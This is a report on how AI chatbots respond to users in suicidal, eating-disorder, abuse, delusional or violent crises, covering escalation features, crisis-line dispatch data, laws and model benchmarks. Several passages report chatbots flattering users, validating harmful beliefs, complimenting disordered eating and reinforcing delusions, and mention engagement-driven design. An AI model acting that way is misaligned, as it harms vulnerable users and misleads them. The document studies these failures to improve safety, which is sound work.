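The large improvements in the table also need some caution, because the scores partly measure whether a model follows instructions that resemble the marking scheme. Most of the original faults were failures to respond to signs of risk or distress, and the protocol instructs models to respond to those signs. For GPT-4o-mini on the Reddit posts, these faults fell from 37.7% of replies to 1.2%.

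Goel and colleagues report clinician checks and automated scores, but they did not ask people in distress whether the replies helped. The protocol's crisis reply ends with a good question, but the experiment used only single posts, so it did not test what a model would write if the person answered that she was not safe and had nobody to call.

### Dependence and abandonment

Some clinicians think it is dangerous in itself for a chatbot to keep a suicidal person talking. Frances accuses OpenAI of programming ChatGPT for engagement and ignoring the harm that validation could do to vulnerable users. According to Whiteside, such harm might develop because chatbots agree with people and can come to feel like real relationships. She adds that the brain can learn to treat suicidal thinking as a source of relief, which makes the thoughts return, and that chatbots can reinforce this cycle. If Dana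 writes every night, feels slightly better and tells nobody, that relief may keep her from seeking lasting help.

Whiteside has decades of experience in suicide prevention and has had suicidal thoughts herself, so her account deserves weight. But she cites no study showing this cycle in chatbot users.

Judd and colleagues warn of the opposite danger. People often tell a chatbot things they feel unable to tell anyone else. If its replies then become distant, they may feel dismissed or abandoned, and decide that their thoughts are too shameful to mention again. Earlier research links this kind of stigma with depression, distrust and poorer adherence to treatment. This evidence is also indirect, because it concerns how people, rather than chatbots, treat those with mental illness, and the study of OLMo-2-32b did not measure how anyone felt about the model's replies.

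Both concerns can be right, because they apply to different kinds of conversation. A chatbot that followed Whiteside's advice would stay in the conversation, but always with the aim of bringing in other people. She wants chatbots to push harder for human contact as distress rises. For someone in acute crisis, she suggests a reply that offers to get them through the next ten minutes, connects them with 988 and shares ways to lower their stress while they are on the line.

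The worry about validation is easier to manage if a chatbot treats Dana's feelings and her beliefs differently. It can acknowledge how she feels by writing "That sounds exhausting", but no chatbot should write "They probably would manage better", which endorses a belief that may be driving her towards suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz give the example of a therapist who acknowledges that a patient feels like a burden, then asks if they can look at the evidence for that together. A chatbot could ask Dana what makes her think her sister would be better off, and leave her room to answer.

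Whiteside also wants chatbots to repeat "I'm a machine" every time suicidal thoughts come up. The reminder is honest and may weaken the illusion of friendship, but in every reply it could sound like a way of ending the conversation, the effect Judd and colleagues worry about. It seems better to say it when Dana begins to treat the chatbot as her only confidant than each time suicidal thoughts come up, but this is a guess that researchers could easily test.

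Dependence is also a commercial question, because a company that counts messages may treat a lonely user's nightly return as a success. OpenAI says that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders cannot tell how it separates beneficial time from the rest, and an hour with a suicidal user at midnight could be beneficial or not. Knowing whether Dana slept afterwards, called her sister or kept an appointment would be more informative than knowing how long she talked.

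The chatbot can work towards such results without cutting her off. After she has talked for a while, it can ask what she will do when she closes the app, who she could tell about tonight, and whether she would like help writing a message to that person. She may find messaging someone she knows easier than phoning a stranger.

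## Alerting relatives, crisis services or the police

A chatbot can offer to help Dana write to her sister, but she may close the app without sending anything. If the company believes she is in danger, it could contact somebody itself. Involving another person in this way is called escalation, and Dana may lose control over who knows what she wrote.

### Five ways to bring in another person

The table runs roughly from the least to the most intrusive option.

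| Option | Who decides | What the other person learns | Has the user consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Software shows it, and the user decides whether to call | Nothing unless she calls | Yes, by calling |
| Direct transfer to a counsellor | The user, if the chatbot asks her first | Whatever the company passes on, from nothing to the whole chat | Yes, if the chatbot asked |
| Contact chosen in advance | Company reviewers | That she discussed suicide in a worrying way | Yes, but months earlier |
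| Parent | Company reviewers | That there may be a serious self-harm concern | The teenager agreed to link the accounts |
| Emergency services | Company staff, a counsellor or a relative | Usually her name, where she is and why someone is worried | Often not |

Circumstances can change the order. A message to a violent father may do a teenager more harm than a visit from a kind paramedic.

Direct transfer is the least developed of the five. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users to human support instead of referring them elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. It said this would take time.

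A transfer could spare Dana from dialling a number and telling her story again, but there may not be enough counsellors. The 988 Lifeline received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and spring 2026, an average of about 120,000 a week, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Many live outside the United States, but if one in eight accepted a transfer, crisis lines around the world would together receive more new contacts each week than 988 has averaged.

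The counsellor would also follow the crisis line's rules, not the chatbot's. At 988, those rules can require sending emergency services to someone who has refused them. A chatbot should tell Dana this before connecting her, because she may be willing to talk to a counsellor but not to risk a visit from the police.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. Its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes the current procedure.

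Suppose Dana sets up the feature in June, when she is feeling well. She names her sister in ChatGPT's settings, giving an email address and perhaps a phone number. Dana can name only one person, who must be an adult, and she needs a personal account because the feature does not work in shared workspaces such as an employer's. Her sister gets an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If her sister declines or doesn't reply, Dana can ask someone else.

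In October, Dana tells ChatGPT that she is thinking of killing herself. If OpenAI's automated monitoring flags the conversation as a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her sister. It also encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained people then reviews the conversation. OpenAI promises that nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify her sister unless Dana has received this warning.

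If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, ChatGPT sends Dana's sister a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app. The message says that Dana discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious safety concern, and asks her sister to get in touch with her. It includes none of the chat and warns that the system may have misjudged how Dana feels.

The notice to Dana is the best part of this design because it lets her ring her sister first and explain in her own words. OpenAI has not said whether she can stop the alert at that point. She can remove her sister in the settings at any time, but it is unclear whether this halts a review already under way.

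The procedure is also too slow for some crises. OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour, but some people act within minutes of deciding. An alert is more likely to help someone whose crisis lasts for hours, or who is still undecided.

### What the contact has to do

The alert leaves the hardest decision to Dana's sister. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to find a private moment, say that she cares, and ask plainly whether Dana is thinking about ending her life. She should avoid making Dana feel guilty, including by saying how much Dana's death would hurt her. If Dana doesn't want to talk and seems able to stay safe, her sister should respect that and offer to bring in someone else Dana trusts. If her sister believes Dana is in immediate danger, she should call emergency services or a helpline.

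OpenAI stresses that the contact is not responsible for keeping the person safe, but a sister who gets this message at midnight and can't reach Dana will probably feel responsible. She has to judge the danger without seeing what Dana wrote, and if she is frightened, she may call the police when a reviewer who had read the whole chat would not.

Sending the transcript would give Dana's sister more information, but it would expose everything else Dana had confided, perhaps including complaints about her sister. A better compromise might be to let Dana write a note when she sets up the feature, which the system would send with any alert. The note could include whom to ring if Dana doesn't answer and whether she is afraid of the police.

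### A feature that few people may find

Trusted Contact works only for people who have set it up. In September 2026, NPR tried to find out how ChatGPT tells users about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A producer who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account, and the sign-up process did not mention the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted it was part of ChatGPT.

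OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who are typing and seem to be in distress. She described adoption as "good" but gave no numbers. OpenAI is still changing when and how ChatGPT offers it.

A crisis is a late time to suggest the feature, though that is better than never mentioning it. The contact may take a week to accept, and a person who is thinking only about death is in a poor state to choose one. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. It could do this when someone opens an account, the way a doctor's receptionist asks for an emergency contact.

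Ursula Whiteside tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues held, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. But these participants belonged to peer support groups and already knew that talking to others could help them.

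Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that the feature will reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Someone who believes she is a burden has a reason not to name a contact. Dana, who thinks everyone would be better off without her, might not want to trouble her sister with an invitation. Lockman still thinks anything that connects people could help, but she wants to see research before she believes the feature saves lives.

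### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, eight months before Trusted Contact. The table compares the two features. Its information on parental alerts comes from OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The adult user and the contact | The teenager and the parent, when they link their accounts |
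| Alerts after set-up | The feature exists only for this purpose | On by default |
| Concern that leads to an alert | Suicide | Serious self-harm, or a ban for conversations about violence |
| Human review | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the user before review | Yes | None described |
| Chat shared | No | No |
| Ending the arrangement | Either person can withdraw | Either can unlink, and the parent learns if the teenager does |

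In *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its parental controls announcement, OpenAI says it is better to alert a parent who can step in than to stay silent, even if there is sometimes no real danger. This is reasonable for most families, since a needless conversation with a worried parent does little lasting damage, but it is a poor rule for a teenager whose distress comes from the parent who is alerted. Each teenager can link with only one parent or guardian, so the choice of adult matters a great deal.

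A 15-year-old may also have agreed to link her accounts because a parent insisted, or because she wanted the study settings, without thinking about what would happen if she wrote about suicide. Her consent is therefore weaker than Dana's. OpenAI could strengthen it by telling her that an alert is likely, as it tells adults. She could then speak to her parent first, or explain why that parent is the wrong person to alert. But she might also stop writing, or attempt suicide before anyone reached her.

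Speed is a problem here too. When the controls launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents should expect an alert hours after a conversation was flagged. The alerts also end when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. A young woman who has relied on them then has no one for ChatGPT to alert until she sets up Trusted Contact, so it would be good for ChatGPT to suggest it when she turns 18.

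### OpenAI's position on the police

OpenAI has changed its position on contacting the authorities about teenagers at risk, but apparently not about adults. In August 2025 it was not referring any self-harm cases to the police. A few weeks later, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Fox News quotes him as calling this "very reasonable" for young people who talk seriously about suicide.

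OpenAI was more tentative when it announced parental controls at the end of September. It was still working out how and when it would contact the police or other emergency services. Its example was an imminent threat to life when a parent could not be reached. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) stated that the company notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to other people. For users at risk of suicide or self-harm, the post describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, alerts to parents and the upcoming Trusted Contact feature, but does not mention the police.

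An adult who uses ChatGPT can reasonably conclude from these statements that OpenAI does not report suicidal users to the police. A teenager can't tell what would happen, because OpenAI promised a procedure in 2025 but has not described a finished one in these posts. The company should publish the rule, including who decides whether to alert someone and what information they share, because some teenagers who have to guess will assume the worst and keep quiet.

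### How the 988 Lifeline decides

Human crisis lines have faced the same choice for decades. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health uses federal funding to run the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres. Every centre must follow the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024).

*Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), 988 Lifeline's guide to its policy, states that counsellors must ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. In a text conversation, it recommends asking within the first five to seven messages. Counsellors ask everyone because each person has contacted a suicide prevention service. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot that people also use for recipes and spreadsheets, which needs some sign of risk before it asks.

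988 defines imminent risk much as clinicians do. A counsellor may conclude that someone is at imminent risk if they want to die, intend to, and are able to act on that intention. Dana has stated neither a wish to die nor an intention to act on one, so a counsellor reading her five messages would ask questions but would not have grounds to send anyone.

Even when the risk is imminent, the counsellor first works with the person on a plan to keep her safe, looking for the least invasive measure that will do so. The counsellor might help her find a friend who can stay with her, or send a mobile crisis team to provide mental health care where she is. As a last resort, the counsellor must request emergency services even without her consent, but only if she remains unwilling or unable to keep herself safe or has already begun an attempt.

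A supervisor must be available at all hours, and ideally approves a request for emergency services before the counsellor makes it. The centre must then check that the crew reached the person. A supervisor reviews every such case, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a gentler approach could have worked. The review form records whether staff sought consent and asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document much like the Ulysses contracts described earlier.

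An AI company's reviewers could judge the danger from a chat before contacting the police, but unless they also talked to the user, they could not help her make a plan, ask for her consent or notice that she had calmed down.

### How often 988 sends someone

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper by Vibrant's director of research, has the best figures. Between the financial years 2020 and 2023, the centres that reported these data to Vibrant answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services in response to 38,759 (2.0%). They recorded 16,779 dispatches as voluntary and 16,402 as involuntary. In the remaining cases, the crew could not find the person. About one call in 120 therefore led to an involuntary dispatch, in line with the figure of around 1% in CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*.

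The involuntary dispatches amount to a much higher share, 24.8%, of calls in which counsellors judged the caller to be at imminent risk. That share is approximate because centres reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, and the two groups may not fully overlap. Even so, a woman who is seriously thinking of killing herself tonight would be wrong to take much comfort from the lower figure for all callers.

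Whether a caller is sent emergency services has also depended on which centre answers. In a sample of 42,242 calls from 2007, one centre sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some centres may have received more callers in acute danger, but the network concluded at the time that centres also differed in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it. Drapeau still finds the definition imprecise because it doesn't specify how short a "very short time frame" is.

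From April to September 2021, 28.3% of third-party calls about someone at imminent risk led to an involuntary dispatch and 16.0% to a voluntary one. For imminent-risk calls in general, each share was about 26%. An earlier study of third-party calls, from 2016 to 2018, found that counsellors or callers were more likely to contact emergency services when they didn't know whether an attempt was under way.

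An AI company that reports a user to a crisis line is a third party, and so is a relative who calls after receiving a short alert. They can't always tell the crisis line what the person is doing now, so their calls may lead to force more often than if the person had made contact themselves. To prevent this, the 988 guidance tells counsellors to reach the person directly where they can, for example through a three-way call.

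### Benefits and harms of sending help without consent

The case for sending help is strongest when an attempt has already begun. A study of calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 recorded 33 attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to only six of those people, and in ten cases they took no emergency action. These findings led the network to write its first rules on imminent risk. By 2012, in a study of eight centres, emergency services were sent in 76.8% of attempts in progress.

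The same studies give a reason to try talking first. Eight of the 33 callers changed their minds about the attempt during the call. In the 2012 study, counsellors judged that the risk had fallen enough to make emergency services unnecessary in 192 of 491 imminent-risk calls (39%). These results fit Teismann and colleagues' account of ambivalence returning even during an attempt. But these were the counsellors' own judgements at the end of a call, and the figures do not show how many callers were alive a month later.

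The evidence that unwanted visits harm the people who receive them is mostly testimony, which establishes that serious harm happens but not how often. People with lived experience told Saltz and Leibowicz that these visits can be especially fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. When the police take someone to a hospital against her will, she may also suffer the harms of involuntary hospitalisation that Cholbi lists. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on the experiences of people who sought help and calls for an end to all interventions without consent.

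Critics also doubt that 988's gentler wording has changed much. When the network revised its policy in December 2022, it dropped the term "active rescue" for sending emergency services to people who had not agreed. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the new policy was not very different in practice. Drapeau's figures can't show whether the revision made a difference, because they combine the years before and after it.

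An absolute ban on sending help without consent, as Trans Lifeline proposes, would protect people from police violence and forced treatment. But it would also stop a counsellor from sending an ambulance to someone who lost consciousness before they could agree. A better rule would make an exception for suicide attempts in progress and require sending medical or mental health staff instead of the police where such staff are available.

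The effect of alerting others on people's willingness to speak may matter even more for a chatbot than for a crisis line. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by the Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, 41% were concerned that 988 would send the police if they used it, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail. These fears are far more common than involuntary dispatches. The poll didn't measure how many people avoided calling because of them.

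Chatbot users may be even more sensitive to this risk. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. If she had believed that ChatGPT might call the police, she might have told nobody. But an alert might also have reached her parents in time. One case can't show which effect is larger across millions of users. Researchers could start by comparing what people write before and after a company announces an alert policy.

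### What the law requires

Two American states regulate how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. The operator must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

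New York's law, in effect since November 2025, covers AI companions designed to simulate a lasting, humanlike relationship. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, and must then refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Lawyers can argue about whether a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT fits either definition.

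Both laws depend on what the user "expresses", but neither has a rule for ambiguous remarks, jokes or denials. Dana's first message might count as passive ideation or as exhaustion. A cautious company will show her a helpline number, which is easy to do and satisfies the duty to refer. Neither law requires it to ask her a question or alert anyone. California's annual reports will give the number of referrals shown, without indicating how many went to the right people.

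In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article for the maker of a wellbeing app, Moen (2026) counts three American states that have legislated on chatbots' responses in a crisis, but describes only two of the laws as requiring a crisis protocol. China's rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026. A draft from the previous December went well beyond the American laws. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, it required a human to take over the conversation and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Because the user had to be explicit, the draft would not have covered someone like Dana. For users who did speak openly, the alert would have been automatic, even if a reviewer thought it would do harm.

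### "Don't tell anyone"

Suppose that Dana named her sister in June. Tonight she tells ChatGPT that she intends to kill herself, and adds, "Don't tell anyone."

The chatbot can't promise that and should say so. It could reply, "I can't promise to keep this secret, because your sister may get a message asking her to check on you. What worries you most about her knowing?" It should ask because she could have several reasons for her request. She may be ashamed, afraid of the police, or unwilling to worry her sister. She may also have learned since June that her sister has moved in with someone who used to hit her.

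If the user gives a reason to think that contacting her sister would be unsafe, the company should not send the alert and should offer her another person or a counsellor instead. If she mainly fears being a nuisance, the alert should go ahead once a reviewer has confirmed the danger. She chose her sister when she was well, knew what the message would contain, and could foresee that on a bad night she might not want anyone to know. Her belief that she is a burden is also a poor guide to what her sister would want.

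This argument would be stronger if OpenAI asked users during set-up what it should do if they later object to an alert. Some would want the alert sent anyway, and others would want a veto. Dana agreed to alerts in general but never said whether OpenAI should send one despite a later refusal.

If she has named nobody, the company has more reason to respect her request. It would have to choose a stranger or a relative without knowing whether they would help, and it might not know where she is. It should first offer to connect her with a counsellor, as 988's policy requires before any involuntary step. Calling emergency services against her wishes is defensible only if she has already done something that threatens her life, or if she intends to act now and refuses every other kind of help. Earlier sections set a much higher threshold of risk for such a call than for alerting a contact she had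 chosen.

Her original five messages fall far short of that. If she had added "don't tell anyone" to the first, the chatbot could have truthfully told her that nothing she had written so far gave it reason to involve anyone else, and asked why she had brought it up.

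## Eating disorders, abusive relationships, delusions and threats to others

Dana is torn between living and dying, she would bear most of the harm herself, and a message to her sister would probably help. Other users write about a diet, a husband, a plot against them or someone they want to hurt. Their messages can be just as contradictory as Dana's, but at least one of those three facts is usually different, so a company can't simply reuse its suicide rules.

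### Eating disorders

A user writes, "I've finally got my discipline back. But why am I cold all the time?" She is proud of something that may be making her ill. People usually experience suicidal thoughts as pain, but Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safer for Whom?* that people with eating disorders may experience the illness as part of who they are. Such a person may ask a chatbot to help her continue the disordered behavior, describing it as dieting, fitness or healthy living.

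Clinicians try not to argue with a patient about her weight. They ask how her eating habits help her and how they harm her, and they monitor her physical health, because she can be in medical danger while feeling entirely in control. People of any size can be seriously ill, and under England's guideline on eating disorders (NICE NG69, 2017), clinicians should not use a single measure such as body mass index to decide whether to offer treatment. A chatbot could tell this user that feeling cold all the time can mean the body isn't getting enough food. It could then ask what "discipline" currently involves and suggest that she see a doctor. If she mentions fainting or chest pain, she needs medical help straight away.

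Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice this kind of risk. They gave 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders to three models that anyone can download, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B. Each model answered every question once without a user profile and 16 times with a short invented one. The profiles varied the user's gender, race and body mass index, and 70% of them also mentioned an eating disorder. Claude rated the replies for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping someone hide symptoms.

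High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models saw only the question, even though many of the questions contained the forum's jargon. When a profile disclosed an eating disorder, average safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Without that disclosure, the models often failed to infer the illness. This is a serious weakness because someone who doesn't think she is ill will not disclose an illness. The models refused only 0.04% of the time. They were best at not helping users conceal symptoms, and worst at avoiding general diet advice and not encouraging disordered behaviour.

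The models also answered the same question less carefully when the user had a larger body. Replies to users with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher for Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher for Qwen. Some extra caution with very thin users makes medical sense, but larger users can be at risk too. Women got slightly safer replies than men, and White users slightly safer ones than Black or Asian users. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already found that demographic details could change a model's diagnosis of anorexia when the symptoms stayed the same.

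These scores may understate the risk. One clinician checked a sample of the ratings and agreed with Claude on 74% of them. Where they disagreed, Claude usually rated the risk lower. The test used single messages, so it could not show whether a model would have detected the problem later in a conversation.

#### mpathic's benchmark

mpathic, a Seattle company that AI developers pay to improve their models, tested longer conversations. According to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), licensed clinicians wrote scenarios with both open and subtle signs of risk. Trained clinicians then judged whether each model detected the risk, interpreted it correctly and responded well. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the company evaluated six major models.

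All of them did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. GeekWire reports that their results clustered around a neutral baseline, and gives details for three models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to what clinicians would do and behaved harmfully least often.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the risk was high than when the signs were subtle.
- GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behaviour but also the most likely to give harmful or risky information.

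A kind reply can still be dangerous. In one of the GPT-5.2 failures GeekWire describes, a user casually mentioned a habit that was a clear sign of disordered eating, and the model complimented her on it.

This test is mpathic's own, and the company discloses that it works with several developers whose models it may have evaluated, though it says it applies the same standards to everyone. The models are also several versions old. But Wang and colleagues found the same weakness with different models and a different method, which makes the main result more believable.

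#### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tests its models on single messages about disordered eating, some risky and others harmless questions about nutrition, fitness or recovery. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. The second and third columns give the share of risky messages that got a harmless reply.

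| Model | Without standing instructions | On Claude.ai | Harmless questions refused on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.70% | 99.70% | 0.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.07% | 99.55% | 0.31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.88% | 99.64% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.89% | 99.67% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95.69% | 99.43% | 0% |

Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to about one risky message in 23 without the instructions that Claude normally gets on Claude.ai, and to about one in 175 with them. According to Anthropic, the instructions tell Claude not to give exact numbers about food or dieting to a user who may have an eating disorder. A company that builds its own app on the model has to write similar instructions itself, and a fitness app without them may serve the users who need them. Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest model, since Anthropic's *Announcements* lists Fable 5.2 in November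 2026.

Anthropic publishes no scores for longer conversations about eating, but its policy experts read them and describe what they see. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more often calculated figures about a user's body or diet to convince her that her situation was serious. Eating disorder experts advise against drawing attention to such numbers, which a person with anorexia may treat as a target or an achievement. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was less likely to volunteer figures when a user described binge eating, but still tended to when she described restricting her food, mostly to persuade her to eat more. It was also more willing to comment on a user's health from a photo of her body. The Claude.ai instructions reduced both behaviors.

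The worst error a chatbot can make with a user who has an eating disorder is to help them pursue the illness more effectively. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), which draws on consultations with eating disorder specialists, is about models that make this kind of error by adapting uncritically to unsafe requests. Refusing every question about food would be a poor remedy, because most such questions are ordinary. Telling the user's family is seldom urgent unless the user is medically unwell, and it may teach the user to hide the illness better.

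### Abusive relationships

A woman writes, "He's lovely most of the time. I want to take the kids to my mum's, but he'd fall apart without me." She wants both to leave and to stay, and she may have good reasons for each. She may love him, depend on his income or fear losing her children.

Her hesitation may also be an accurate judgement of the danger. In a study of women killed by their partners in eleven American cities, Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues (2003) found that the risk of being killed was much higher when a woman had separated from a highly controlling man. Although it is reasonable to strengthen Dana's wish to live, it is not reasonable to push this woman to leave in the same way, because leaving without preparation could get her killed.

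When a woman is being abused by her partner, the World Health Organization's 2014 handbook for health workers recommends that they listen, ask about her needs and concerns, show that they believe her, help her become safer and connect her with support. It is not their job to convince her to leave or go to the police. A safety plan covers staying as well as leaving. It might include a room with a way out, a code word for a friend, and copies of important documents kept somewhere her partner won't look.

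Much of what a company does for a suicidal user could endanger a woman with an abusive husband. He may read her phone, so he could learn from a crisis banner, an email or a saved conversation that she has been asking for help. He could also find out if the company alerts her mother and her mother rings the house in a panic. Domestic violence organisations warn that even a suddenly empty browsing history can make an abuser suspicious.

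When a woman describes an abusive partner, a chatbot should begin by asking, "Is it safe for you to talk about this on this device?" If it is, the chatbot can offer a domestic violence helpline and ask what she is most worried about tonight. It should let her choose whom to tell and when. If he is attacking her or about to, it should urge her to call the emergency number as soon as she safely can. Leaving the choice to her is more complicated when children are at risk, because they did not choose that risk. In many places, teachers and doctors have to report suspected child abuse whatever the parent wants.

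Ordinary relationship advice can be dangerous for a woman whose partner is abusive. If she asks how to stop making him angry, a literal answer implies that his violence is her fault. Suggesting that she tell him honestly how she feels could provoke him.

Companies publish little about how well their models handle such conversations. mpathic's first three benchmarks cover suicide, eating disorders and misinformation, and the mental health evaluations in Anthropic's two system cards cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic does test requests for help with tracking and surveillance, which matter here because the user may be the abusive partner. "How can I see where my wife is? I worry about her" could come from a worried spouse or an abusive one. Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than Mythos 5 over several turns and without the Claude.ai instructions. The most serious error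 in either conversation is telling the violent partner about her plans or where she is.

### Delusions and mania

Some users feel certain, but their messages also contain signs that they may be ill. A user who writes, "I haven't needed sleep since Sunday and I've never felt better. Help me resign so I can start the company tonight," may be manic. A person with a delusion can be just as certain that her neighbours are poisoning her or that a television presenter is sending her messages.

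Clinicians generally advise against both arguing with a delusion and playing along with it. Someone told that her belief is nonsense will usually defend it and may decide that the speaker is part of the plot, while agreement gives her another reason to act on it. Clinicians usually respond to the feeling, which is real, and then ask about sleep, safety and who is with her.

OpenAI published an example of such a reply in October 2025. The user believes that aircraft are targeting her and stealing her thoughts, and she begs for help stopping it. ChatGPT acknowledges that she is scared, then says that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It explains that stress can make harmless things feel hostile, offers a grounding exercise, suggests people she could talk to and asks what frightens her most.

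The reply separates the feeling from the belief and ends with a good question. But its flat denial comes close to arguing about the belief, which clinicians avoid, and it is very long for someone in a panic. A shorter version might be, "That sounds terrifying. I don't think planes can take your thoughts, but I can see how real it feels. Have you slept, and is anyone with you?"

OpenAI also published test results for conversations about psychosis, mania and related symptoms. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, its automated grader rated 92% of the new GPT-5 model's replies as what the company wanted, compared with 27% for the previous version. The previous version had scored 77% on a similar test about suicide. The two tests use different conversations, so the gap between its scores is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models trained to be agreeable do especially badly when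 the user is sure of something false.

Human experts saw a smaller improvement. They reviewed 677 replies to difficult conversations of this kind and found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. GPT-4o is older than the model used for comparison in the automated test, so the two results don't contradict each other. Across all the topics they reviewed, the experts agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases. The 92% score against OpenAI's own rules is therefore less impressive than it looks, because clinicians might not agree that all those replies were good.

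mpathic's misinformation benchmark did not concern delusions, but it tested a related weakness. The models seldom stated falsehoods outright. They more often reinforced a doubtful belief or expressed too much confidence in it, and mpathic found that this was worse over several turns, when a model could gradually amplify a user's flawed reasoning. GeekWire reports that Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3 did worst.

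Acknowledging the feeling is harder with mania, because the user is delighted. A chatbot can say that she sounds full of energy without calling the company a brilliant idea. It should then try to delay anything she can't undo, for example by suggesting that she not send her resignation letter until she has slept and spoken to someone who knows her well. If she has had episodes before, she may have written down what she wants others to do in the next one. This kind of agreement, called a Ulysses contract, is most useful in mania.

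When a user believes that people are watching her, the main danger is that the chatbot will agree, which can lead her to act on the belief within days. Secretly alerting her brother would also be a serious mistake, because she would find out that a company really had been reading her messages and had told him. If the company is going to contact anyone, the chatbot should tell her. It should also find out whether she believes her brother is one of the people against her.

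### Threats to others

A man writes, "I'm going to make my brother regret what he did," and a minute later, "relax, I'm only venting." He may well be venting, but if he isn't, the person who suffers will be his brother, who never agreed to that risk. The debate over soft paternalism therefore has little bearing on this case, because stopping the man would protect someone else.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist recognised as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her two months later. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient is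 a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

The defendants objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. The court answered that it expected reasonable skill, not perfection, and that the therapist in this case had predicted correctly. In his dissent, Justice William Clark feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that fewer would get the treatment that might have prevented violence. AI companies face the same two problems with suicidal users: they cannot reliably predict who will act, and users may stop confiding. Both problems get worse when a single rule covers millions of people.

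American states have since adopted different versions of the duty. California now limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states permit therapists to give a warning but don't require it. The duty also rests on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient, and it is doubtful whether a company has that relationship with everyone who uses its chatbot.

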